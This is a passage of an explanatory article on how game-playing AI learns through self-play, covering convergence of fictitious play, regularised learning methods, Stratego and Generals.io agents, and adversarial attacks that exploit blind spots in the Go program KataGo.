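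Wang showed that play can near equilibrium slowly even when no ties occur after the first round, using a game with ten options per player. Nine of the options form three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors. The tenth is played only in the first round, to set the starting totals. Play stays inside one copy for a long stretch, then moves to the next. The payoffs that link the copies cancel the progress made in each one, so every stretch begins almost as if play had just started.

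The qth stretch lasts a number of rounds proportional to q² and raises the highest total by an amount proportional to q. After q stretches, the total number of rounds, t, is therefore proportional to q³, and the highest total is proportional to q². Dividing the highest total by t gives a gap proportional to 1/q, or t^(−1/3). In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the number of rounds after q stretches is proportional to q², and the highest total is proportional to q.

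*Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) extends this result by constructing, for each whole number k ≥ 2, a game with (k + 1)² − 5 options per player in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k). Again, no ties occur after a prescribed first move.

The construction starts with rock-paper-scissors and enlarges it repeatedly. Each step from k to k + 1 keeps the old game intact and adds 2k + 3 options. One of the new options becomes the best response only after play has spent a long stretch inside the old game. The other new options then restore the old game's relative totals, with every total at a higher level, so play can go through another long stretch inside the old game.

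| k | Options per player | Rate | Increase in rounds for a tenfold smaller gap, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | t^(−1/2) | 100 times |
| 3 | 11 | t^(−1/3) | 1,000 times |
| 4 | 20 | t^(−1/4) | 10,000 times |
| 6 | 44 | t^(−1/6) | 1 million times |
| 8 | 76 | t^(−1/8) | 100 million times |

No single exponent can hold for all zero-sum games, because for any given exponent, play in some game in the series nears equilibrium more slowly. Abernethy and colleagues developed the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini and verified it in the proof checker Lean. A team at Google obtained a similar result with an AI system at about the same time.

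These games are still far from Robinson's bound, which is t^(−1/150) when each player has 76 options. It is not known whether any game comes close to that bound without contrived tie-breaking.

### Double oracle can crawl without cycling

The double oracle algorithm builds a collection of policies by repeatedly adding best responses. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) prove in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that it can need a vast number of rounds even when each player's equilibrium is a single policy.

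In their main example, both players secretly choose a whole number below some limit n. The player with the bigger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is bigger by exactly one. At equilibrium, both players choose the largest number allowed. But the best response to an opponent who always chooses 40 is 41, because any higher number earns only 1 point. The highest number in the collection can therefore rise by at most one per round. From random starting numbers, the expected number of rounds to reach equilibrium is proportional to n.

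The rules can be very short even when n is enormous. Players can choose their numbers one binary digit at a time, without seeing each other's digits, and 30 digits allow more than a billion numbers. Each extra digit adds only a few positions to the game but doubles the number of rounds needed. The algorithm takes exponentially long to reach even a rough approximation to equilibrium.

The bigger number always wins in this game, so play never cycles and each new highest number improves on all the earlier ones. Ordinary self-play with exact best responses would climb just as slowly. A larger pool of opponents would not help, because each best response improves on the last by only the smallest possible step.

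This example needs no special tie-breaking, but it requires that players cannot see everything that has happened. Zhang and Sandholm have similar results for zero-sum games in which players can see the current position, but these require stronger assumptions. In one, the starting policies are random, but the algorithm must choose the least helpful best response whenever several tie. In another, only one sequence of moves leads to each position, and the starting policies and the choice among tied equilibria must be unhelpful too. They note that in practice double oracle and its variants often reach strong play within tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games too large to list.

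### What the worst cases mean for real games

The slowest games for fictitious play depend on extremely precise payoffs. In the game for k = 4, the largest payoff numerator has 320 digits, and play takes about 10⁶⁷ rounds to complete the first full phase of the pattern. For k = 6, it takes about 10¹⁷⁴² rounds. Abernethy and colleagues say that their proof uses generous safety margins and that such large numbers may not be necessary. They also note that a game with a slower long-run rate can have a smaller gap at any particular time.

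Simulating these games required exact fractions because ordinary computer arithmetic would round away the small differences that decide the next choice. A neural network that learns from sampled games makes far larger errors than rounding does, so it would be unlikely to follow the same path. The proofs show that fast progress can't be guaranteed in every game, but they give no reason to expect such slow progress in Go or poker.

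Wang's ten-option game is less extreme, and a computer can run enough rounds to show the slowdown. The formulas in the proof give a gap of roughly 0.0011 after about 38 million rounds, compared with about 0.0002 in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. The gap is noticeably larger, but the player is still close to equilibrium.

In experiments on games not designed to slow convergence, play has mostly converged at Karlin's rate. Daskalakis and Pan saw this rate in games with random payoffs, and *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) reports roughly the same rate over 10,000 rounds in three families of games with up to 25 options per player.

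The fast rate has been proved for a much narrower range of games. It holds when each player has two options. It also holds for number-matching games in which each match can have its own positive payoff, provided each player breaks ties in a fixed order. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, added a family of larger rock-paper-scissors games. The options form a ring, and each one beats the neighbour on one side, loses to the neighbour on the other and draws with the rest. The stakes can differ around the ring, and the players can use any tie-breaking rule, but both must use the same rule and start from the same policy. Nobody has found a general test for whether the fast rate holds in a given game.

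Even Karlin's rate is slow if every round means training a neural network. AlphaStar's entire league produced almost 900 saved players, and even in rock-paper-scissors, exact fictitious play still has a gap of 0.044 after 900 rounds. With so few rounds, the long-run exponent probably matters less than how good the early policies are and how much each new one adds.

Fictitious play is slow partly because its average gives the newest response the same weight as every earlier one, so old mistakes fade slowly. In *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) instead choose the weight of each new response to make the duality gap as small as possible, subject to a small minimum weight. They prove that the gap then shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of rounds, so a tenfold smaller gap takes only about ten times as many rounds. The constant depends on the game and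 could be large. Choosing the weight also requires calculating the duality gap at each step, which is easy with a payoff table but infeasible for a game like Go.

### Outside zero-sum games, the average may never settle

Robinson's proof depends on one player's gain being the other's loss. Shapley (1963), in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, gives a game without this property in which fictitious play never reaches equilibrium. The game is equivalent to rock-paper-scissors, except that a draw is the worst result for both players.

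Suppose the winner scores 2, the loser scores 1, and both score 0 for a draw. The only equilibrium is still to choose each option a third of the time, which earns each player an average of 1 point. If the first player starts with rock and the second with scissors, the second soon switches to paper, which beats rock. The first then switches to scissors, the second to rock, and so on.

If players keep their current choice when totals tie, the next switches come after 3, 9, 24, 63 and 162 more rounds. Each run is about two and a half times as long as the one before, so the latest run always makes up more than half of the record and the average keeps swinging. Shapley found that the average circles the equilibrium without converging to it. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, runs grow by only two rounds at a time, so each new run is a smaller share of the record and the average steadies.

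The players score more this way than at equilibrium, because they never draw and so share 3 points in every round instead of an average of 2.

Fictitious play does converge in some of these games. Moon's list includes games in which both players always receive the same payoff, and nearly all games in which one player has only two options. But Shapley's example is not a rare exception. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* shows that, in general, play in non-zero-sum games cannot converge in cycles to an equilibrium in which both players mix among more than two options.

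In *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, Foster and Young found that fictitious play can fail to converge even in certain games where the players aim to coordinate. When players in these games instead gradually forgot old moves and added a little randomness, they coordinated in the long run with probability one.

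## Updates that circle the equilibrium, and the regularisation that stops them

Fictitious play and the double oracle algorithm compute a complete best response in every round. Most neural-network training instead makes the moves that did well slightly more likely after each batch of games. These small steps avoid sudden jumps from rock to paper to scissors, but two players who learn this way can still circle the equilibrium without getting closer to it. The learning rule causes this cycling, so changing the rule can stop it, even when the learner has no pool of past opponents.

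### Small steps that overshoot

Follow-the-regularised-leader is a family of small-step learning rules. As in fictitious play, each player keeps a running total, S(a), of what each option a would have scored so far. It then plays the policy x that maximises

Σ x(a) S(a) − h(x).

The regulariser, h, is a penalty that is smallest when the policy spreads its choices evenly. The rule would be fictitious play without this penalty, which makes the player shift gradually towards options that have done well.

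A common choice for h is Σ x(a) ln x(a), which rises as the policy becomes less random. It gives the multiplicative-weights rule. In each round, a player multiplies the probability of each option by e to the power (η × that option's average score), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. The step size, η, controls how fast the policy changes.

In matching pennies, two players each call heads or tails. The first wins 1 point if the calls match, and the second wins 1 point if they differ. At equilibrium, both call heads half the time. Suppose the first player starts by calling heads 75 per cent of the time, the second starts at 50 per cent, and the step size is 1.

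In the first round, both of the first player's options have an average payoff of zero, so its policy stays the same. The second player's average payoff is −0.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails. Its new weights are 0.5 × e^(−0.5) = 0.303 for heads and 0.5 × e^(0.5) = 0.824 for tails, so its chance of playing heads falls to 27 per cent. In the second round, heads now loses on average for the first player, so its chance of playing heads falls to 54 per cent. The second player is still responding to an opponent that plays heads 75 per cent of the time, so its own chance of heads falls further, to 12 per cent.

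| Rounds played | First player's chance of heads | Second player's chance of heads | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 54% | 12% | 0.85 |
| 4 | 5% | 27% | 1.36 |
| 6 | 4% | 94% | 1.79 |
| 8 | 65% | 99.7% | 1.29 |
| 10 | 99% | 97% | 1.92 |
| 12 | 99.95% | 37% | 1.26 |

After 12 rounds the players have gone all the way round the equilibrium and are much further from it than when they started. The largest possible gap in this game is 2.

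### What the recurrence theorem covers

*Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studied two-player zero-sum games in which the steps are infinitely small, so both players adjust continuously. It proved that if the game has an equilibrium in which both players use all their options, then from almost every starting point, play returns infinitely often to points arbitrarily close to where it began. Giving the two players different regularisers changes the path but does not stop the cycling.

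The proof combines two facts. The first is that a group of nearby starting points, described by the differences between each player's running totals, keeps the same volume as play continues. The group may stretch and bend, but it cannot shrink to a single point. The volume stays constant because the scores of a player's options depend only on the opponent's policy.

The second fact is that play keeps a fixed distance from equilibrium, in a particular sense. With multiplicative weights, the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two policies differ:

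KL(p, q) = Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)).

The divergence between two policies is zero only when they are identical. The sum of the two players' divergences from equilibrium stays constant, which keeps play within a bounded region. A group of points that stays in a bounded region and never shrinks must eventually overlap the place where it started. Henri Poincaré proved this in 1890 while studying the motion of three bodies under gravity.

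If no equilibrium uses every option, the players gradually abandon those that appear in no equilibrium, then circle among the rest. Mertikopoulos and colleagues note that play can settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and neither player randomises in it. Cycling is therefore a particular problem in games such as poker, where good players have to be unpredictable. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) extended the recurrence result to games with many moves and hidden information, again for equilibria that use every option.

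Real training takes steps of finite size, which can carry play further from equilibrium. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) treats each step as a short straight line that approximates a curved path. A step along the tangent to a circle lands outside the circle, so the distance from equilibrium never shrinks. If the equilibrium uses every option, play repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to abandoning some option. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) finds that multiplicative weights strays far from equilibrium in almost all zero-sum games, although the paper's main theorem does not cover ordinary rock-paper-scissors.

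A smaller step size slows the drift away from the equilibrium but does not stop it. Close to the equilibrium of matching pennies, each round with step size η multiplies the distance from it by √(1 + η²), which is 1.41 for a step size of 1 and 1.005 for a step size of 0.1. At a step size of 0.1, a full circle takes about 63 rounds and increases the distance by about 37 per cent.

As in fictitious play, the average policy over all rounds can approach equilibrium while the current policy keeps moving. In the continuous-time version, the average policy's duality gap shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is elapsed time. But Perolat and colleagues point out that neural networks are hard to average over time, so a developer would much rather have a final policy that is good by itself.

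### Solving a series of easier games

Follow-the-regularised-leader already contains a penalty, but it only smooths the player's response to the running totals. The totals themselves never fade, so an old advantage keeps pushing the policy in the same direction until new losses cancel it. Perolat and colleagues put a second penalty into the reward itself. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a reference policy for each player, such as one that picks every option equally often.
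2. Subtract a penalty from each player's reward when it makes a choice more likely than its reference policy does, and add a bonus when it makes the choice less likely.
3. Train until both players settle at the equilibrium of this altered game.
4. Make the resulting policies the new references and repeat.

If a player with policy π and reference ρ chooses option a, and its opponent with policy π′ and reference ρ′ chooses a′, the player's altered reward is

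game reward − α ln(π(a)/ρ(a)) + α ln(π′(a′)/ρ′(a′)).

The number α sets the strength of the penalty. The last term gives each player whatever its opponent loses in penalties, so the game remains zero-sum. A player's average penalty over its choices is α times the KL divergence between its policy and its reference.

With this change, the updates spiral inward instead of circling. In the continuous version, the players' distance from the altered game's equilibrium falls at a rate of at least α times its current size. But this equilibrium differs from the original game's, so the fourth step is needed.

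Perolat and colleagues illustrate the shift with a version of matching pennies in which the first player wins 10 points instead of 1 if both players choose the second option. At the true equilibrium, each player chooses the first option 11 times in 13 (about 85 per cent). With α = 1 and references that start at 50 per cent, the repeated solutions are as follows.

| Altered game | First player's chance of the first option | Second player's chance of the first option |
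|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 90% |
| 2 | 83% | 91% |
| 3 | 88% | 87% |
| 4 | 87% | 84% |
| 5 | 85% | 83% |
| 6 | 84% | 84% |

The solutions overshoot a little, but their combined KL divergence from the true equilibrium falls every time. At the true equilibrium, policy and reference are the same, so the penalty is zero and the policies stop changing. The guarantee assumes that the players solve each altered game exactly, which a neural network can only approximate.

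DeepMind applied this method, under the name regularised Nash dynamics, to Stratego, a board game in which each player arranges 40 pieces whose identities the opponent cannot see. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that the resulting program, DeepNash, learned from scratch through self-play and reached the level of human experts. DeepNash did not search ahead during games. Earlier programs for Go and poker did, but Stratego has too much hidden information for their search methods to be practical.

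### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria...*, put the penalty into the update instead of the reward. Their method, magnetic mirror descent, calls the reference policy a magnet. If πₜ is the current policy, ρ the magnet and qₜ(a) the average score of option a, the next policy is the π that maximises

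Σ π(a) qₜ(a) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ).

The first term favours options that score well, the second keeps the policy near the magnet, and the third limits how far it moves in one step. For a single decision, the answer is

πₜ₊₁(a) ∝ [πₜ(a) × ρ(a)^(αη) × e^(η qₜ(a))]^(1/(1 + αη)),

where ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. If α is zero, this is the multiplicative-weights rule. If α is positive, the power 1/(1 + αη) shrinks the effect of every earlier round a little more each time, so old advantages fade.

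If the players in the matching-pennies example keep the same start and step size but add an even-handed magnet with α = 1, the duality gap falls from 0.50 to 0.27 after two rounds, 0.14 after four and 0.009 after 12. Without the magnet, it was 1.26 after 12 rounds.

Sokota and colleagues prove that the distance from the regularised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + αη at each step, as long as the step size η is small enough compared with the penalty strength α. A stronger penalty therefore allows larger steps. If α is zero, the guarantee no longer holds, and they note that a closely related method then cycles or diverges at any step size.

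In matching pennies, a magnet that plays heads and tails equally often causes no error because the equilibrium does the same. In most games, a fixed magnet leads to a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often but still sometimes choose worse ones. The players remain somewhat exploitable however long training lasts. To fix this, a developer can weaken the penalty over time or move the magnet slowly towards the current policy.

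Sokota and colleagues compared both approaches with counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard way to compute equilibria in poker, on small versions of poker, liar's dice and Hex. At each decision, counterfactual regret minimisation adds up how much better each action would have done than the player's actual policy, and favours the actions with the largest totals. Both approaches performed about as well as or better than the standard version of this method, but an improved version of it performed best. In one small poker game, magnetic mirror descent took fewer than 1,000 rounds to reach an exploitability that the earlier regularised method of Perolat and colleagues took about 200,000 rounds to reach.

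These results are experimental. *NashDreamer* (2026) reports that magnetic mirror descent has no known proof of convergence to a true equilibrium when the magnet moves or the penalty weakens.

### A test with exact exploitability

Magnetic mirror descent closely resembles policy-gradient methods, which were already widely used and adjust a network in the direction that raises its expected reward. The most common one, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits the size of each update and usually includes a bonus for randomness. These features have much the same effect as the two KL terms. Yet many researchers believed PPO failed in games with hidden information, and they used it mainly as a weak baseline.

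Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, suspected that earlier experiments had used poor settings, in particular too small a bonus for randomness. They wrote programs that compute exact exploitability in five games: a version of liar's dice, and four versions of tic-tac-toe and three-by-three Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. In each game, a player can face between about 6 million and 27 million distinct situations, far more than in the games for which researchers usually report exploitability.

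The study compared seven methods. Three were ordinary policy-gradient methods, including PPO and magnetic mirror descent. The others were regularised Nash dynamics, PSRO, a neural-network version of fictitious play, and ESCHER, which adapts counterfactual regret minimisation to neural networks. For each method and game, the study tried 50 combinations of settings, then retrained the best five with ten new random starts each. The comparison took 7,000 training runs.

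The three ordinary policy-gradient methods did best and were roughly equal. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. PSRO was weak in most games, although it sometimes found an exact equilibrium in one version of Hex. Neural fictitious play and regularised Nash dynamics occasionally matched the policy-gradient methods but usually did worse.

This is good evidence that a well-tuned regularised learner doesn't need a pool of opponents in games of this size, but weaker evidence against pools in general. Rudolph and colleagues tested the original PSRO but none of its many later variants, four of the five games are similar, and every run stopped after 10 million steps, when exploitability was probably still falling. They also expected the policy-gradient methods to win, so they say readers should scrutinise how they tuned the competing methods, and they published all the settings and results to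 make this possible.

Regularised self-play also has a problem with noisy feedback. The estimate of how good a move was usually comes from how the rest of the game went, which depends partly on later random choices. This noise fades in a game such as Go as the policy becomes more certain, but it persists in poker, where a good policy has to keep randomising. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the noise by averaging over the choices a player might have made at later moves, instead of using only the one it made. In medium-sized games, this cut exact exploitability by more than 15 per cent compared with well-tuned alternatives.

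### Ataraxos

The strongest evidence from a large game comes from Ataraxos, a Stratego program that Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues built and described in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025). Stratego has more than 10³³ ways to arrange the pieces. Ataraxos learned entirely from its own games, without human examples or a league of opponents.

One network arranges the pieces and another moves them. Training begins with strong regularisation and large updates, then reduces both together. The regularisation for moves pulls the policy towards picking a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for it. Sokota and colleagues found that reducing the regularisation too slowly left the program weak. Reducing it too fast brought quick early gains, but the policy then lost its randomness, stopped improving and was often easy to exploit. Removing the gradual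 reduction of either the regularisation or the learning rate also clearly affected playing strength.

During a game, a third network estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces might be. The program plays out each candidate move against samples of these estimates, then applies one more step of magnetic mirror descent to the current decision. This search raised the program's Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty that kept the search's choice close to the network's own policy, the rating dropped to 1,733. They explain that the search had relied on quirks of the network that other opponents did not share.

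Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. It later won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship. Training used about 160 million games and cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices.

DeepNash used about 5.5 billion games in training, which Sokota and colleagues estimate would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million. It had won 42 of 50 counted games on a website that most of the strongest players had already left. At the 2023 world championship, it won 19 games and lost 9, including one to Niemeijer. The two programs never played each other because DeepNash's code no longer works.

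The same techniques worked in Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces a side. Ataraxos played four series of 50 games against three of the four top-ranked players.

| Opponent | World rank | Version of Ataraxos | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg | 4 | Without search | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Sébastien Crot | 3 | Without search | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Pim Niemeijer | 1 | Without search | 26 | 21 | 3 |
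| Pim Niemeijer | 1 | With search | 31 | 14 | 5 |

Sokota and colleagues also built versions of Ataraxos for two games outside the two-player zero-sum setting that the convergence proofs cover. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, copies of Ataraxos playing together set new records for two to five players, and the two-player team averaged 24.65 points out of 25. In dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third, Ataraxos beat the best previous program, PerfectDou.

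People still contributed some knowledge of Stratego. The networks' input includes which pieces have threatened, fled from or protected others, which human players also watch for. During training, the developers declared a draw after 100 moves without a battle, instead of the 200 allowed in online play, which may have discouraged aimless moves. They also needed a fast and exact simulator, which does not exist for most real-world problems.

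### An agent that trained only against its current self

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, tested an even simpler form of self-play in Generals.io, a real-time strategy game. Players move armies around a grid and try to capture the opponent's base, called a general. They see only their own territory and the cells next to it, and both move every half-second.

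One network controlled both sides, so it only ever played against its current version. It received 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, with no reward for intermediate achievements. Training used PPO with a bonus for randomness and took seven days on four graphics processors. The agent beat Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as its best player ever, by 189 games to 67, and shimatetsu, one of the two highest-rated humans, by 32 to 18. It also finished first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial.

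The agent could not learn the full game from the start. The rules place the generals at least 17 steps apart, and a player that moves at random almost never reaches the other general, so it wins too rarely to learn. Straka and colleagues began with generals 2 to 6 steps apart and increased the distance in five stages, moving on whenever the agent won at least 60 per cent of its test games against a random player. OpenAI Five's developers had solved a similar problem by varying the health of Roshan. In both cases, people changed the training conditions to make early success possible, because changing the update rule cannot make up for a lack of wins to learn from.

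Straka and colleagues then tested several other parts of the method:

- **Averaging the network's weights.** The version they entered in the rankings used a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last 1,000 rounds of training. After the early stages, it was 65 Elo points stronger on average than the latest network, though the advantage had fallen to 32 by the end.
- **Training on selected moves.** Keeping only the moves that had turned out much better or worse than expected made each round cheaper. After 24 hours, runs that did this were 150 to 250 points ahead of runs that used every move.
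- **Rewards for intermediate progress.** Rewarding the agent for its share of land and troops gave it a lead of about 150 points after 24 hours, which shrank to about 90 after 48.
- **Different schedules.** Three ways of reducing the learning rate and the randomness bonus gave similar results, with one run each.

Straka and colleagues suggest that averaging the weights helps the agent retain its ability to play against strategies it no longer meets. If so, averaging partly serves the same purpose as a pool of past versions, even though the agent never plays against past versions of itself. None of these tests removed the randomness bonus or added a pool. They therefore show that the agent could beat the best humans without a league, but not how much of its success came from regularisation or whether a league would have made it stronger.

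### Why beating champions does not measure exploitability

A policy's exploitability depends on the opponent that does best against it, which need not be a champion. Rudolph and colleagues observe that, in complex games, policies with low exploitability tend to win reliably. However, a policy that wins reliably does not necessarily have low exploitability.

Niemeijer's match was a better test than most because he knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, had three weeks to prepare between games, and received an extra $100 for each win. He still won only once. This suggests that Ataraxos has no weakness that a top player can easily find and repeatedly exploit within 20 games. It is weak evidence about weaknesses that would take thousands of games to find, or that no human would think to look for.

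Losses are also hard to interpret. The Generals.io agent lost about a quarter of its games against Mithraaaa, but in a game with hidden information even an equilibrium policy will lose some games through bad luck.

Rudolph and colleagues used games small enough that they could compute exact exploitability in about 30 to 90 seconds. Fan and Farina note that in larger games, researchers often rely on matches against a fixed opponent. A more demanding test is to train a new network to beat the finished policy, as Sokota and colleagues did in 2022 for versions of Hex and tic-tac-toe with hidden moves. This still gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

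## Positions that self-play never visits

Researchers trained new networks to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, and found losing patterns in its play that KataGo had not corrected over millions of games against itself.

A policy learns only from the situations in its training games, and in self-play its own choices largely determine those situations. It can therefore be superhuman in the positions it usually reaches and weak in others. Training doesn't reveal the weakness, because the program measures its errors on the same games it learns from.

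Self-play can also preserve a mistake because the same network judges the position for both sides. If the network wrongly judges a group of stones to be safe, its owner does not defend it and the opponent does not attack it, so the game ends without testing that judgement.

Matches against other versions of the program will not expose an error that all of them share. KataGo's training website rates networks using games between many different KataGo networks. This variety helps to reveal rock-paper-scissors relations, but a new network can still rise in the rankings without correcting an error common to them all.

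### Training an opponent against a frozen KataGo

KataGo learns by self-play and lookahead search, much as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) froze a copy of KataGo and trained another policy, called an adversary, solely to beat that copy. AlphaStar's exploiters had a similar role, but they played against the main agents while those agents were still training, so the main agents could learn from their attacks.

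The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network but not see its weights. During a game, it could only place stones or pass.

An untrained network would lose almost every game to KataGo at full strength, so Wang and colleagues first trained the adversary against an early version. They could do this because KataGo's developers publish its whole training history. As the adversary won more often, they moved on to stronger versions, and then let KataGo search further ahead.

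The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Under the computer rules KataGo used, a few stranded enemy stones could stop a large area from counting as KataGo's territory. The adversary was trained with 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against early passing, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

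Researchers trained a second adversary against the patched version of KataGo, and it found a different weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

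Training this second adversary took 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. The adversary's win rate depended on how many visits, or simulated continuations, KataGo made before each move. These results are for KataGo without the passing patch.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
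| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last two rows cover too few games to show that the tenfold increase made a difference, but the overall decline from 100 per cent is clear.

People can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and an experienced amateur player, studied the adversary's games and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would almost never let a human professional lose to anyone. Other players have used the method against several other strong Go programs.

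### Amateurs beat the adversary

The adversary beats KataGo but is a poor Go player and loses to most amateurs. KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs, so the wins form a cycle that spans almost the entire range of playing strength.

The spinning-top account of Czarnecki and colleagues predicts little cycling among highly skilled players. The adversary is not highly skilled, so it does not directly contradict this prediction. But it breaks the simplified version's rule that players in a weaker layer never beat players in a stronger one. The board-game experiments behind the account did not test for this, because none of the search programs had been trained to beat one particular opponent.

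A pool of KataGo's past versions would probably not have exposed the weakness, because a version that misjudges rings is unlikely to attack them. Old versions also have different weaknesses. The finished adversary did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but poorly against a much earlier one.

### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack had already begun. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a KataGo network making 32 visits a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and its win rate recovered to 47 per cent at 4,096 visits and 17.5 per cent at 100,000.

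Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, along with two others:

- **Added positions.** KataGo continued to start some games from ring positions, and Wu added new examples as players and researchers found them. The share of such games grew to a few tenths of a per cent.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** Over nine rounds, KataGo trained against the latest adversary in 18 per cent of its games and against itself in the rest. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo.
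- **A different network.** KataGo's network was convolutional, which means that it builds up its view of the board mainly by combining information from neighbouring points. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant points directly. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

All three still lost to new attacks.

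| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
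| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, as if it could then capture one back. The superko rule forbids the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives. Training the adversary took only 6 per cent as much computing as training KataGo.

Nine rounds of defence made the program harder to beat. The separately trained adversary's win rate fell from 81 per cent at 512 visits to 4 per cent at 4,096. The adversary from the final round still won 42 per cent at 65,536 visits, but it had used 26 per cent as much computing as the defended program, compared with 14 per cent for the original attack on KataGo. After each round, the defended program could usually beat the adversary it had just trained against and all the earlier ones, as long as it searched at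 least a little.

Each defence therefore worked against known attacks but not against variations of them. Tseng and colleagues note that a human would find the different rings about equally easy to handle. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. However, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

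KataGo's *Extra Networks* warns that a network posted in April 2025 might lack some of the blind-spot corrections still being added to the official networks that year. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, a conversation published in March 2026, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of ring positions it used to get wrong. But he calls the underlying problem "still unsolved", because some unusual combination of ring size, surrounding groups and other details can still cause an error.

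KataGo's developers began switching self-play to transformers in late August 2026, and by November its highest-rated network was a transformer. The run had produced more than 106 million training games by then. The new networks are stronger in ordinary play, but Tseng and colleagues' experiment gives little reason to expect that the new design alone will remove the weakness.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost his first game to KataGo and won the next two, according to 권's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (2026). Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points. The organisers limited KataGo to 20 seconds a move and did not let it compute during Shin's turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game. In that game, Shin chose a long opening sequence that filled much of the board and left KataGo less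 room to catch up. He was protecting his lead in a conventional way rather than attacking a blind spot, so the match is mainly evidence of KataGo's ordinary strength under a tight time limit.

### Missing data, network design or too little search

Wu's main explanation, given in a comment on *Beyond the board*, a summary of the defence experiments, is that rings are too rare in self-play for the network to learn them well. They also vary greatly. The ring may be large or small, the group inside alive or dead, and either may be racing to capture other groups. If a particular arrangement came up once in a million games, even 106 million games would contain only about a hundred examples.

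An old Go problem provides good evidence that self-play programs can learn unusual positions once their training games include them. Igo Hatsuyoron 120, from a Japanese collection of the early 1700s, contains a huge group of stones that looks ready to be captured but that the opponent cannot safely take yet. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* reports that earlier Go programs almost completely failed to analyze it correctly. Wu trained a version of KataGo, the same kind of program, on games that all began from this position. About halfway through a week of training, it started to find promising moves that he had not seen in any human analysis.

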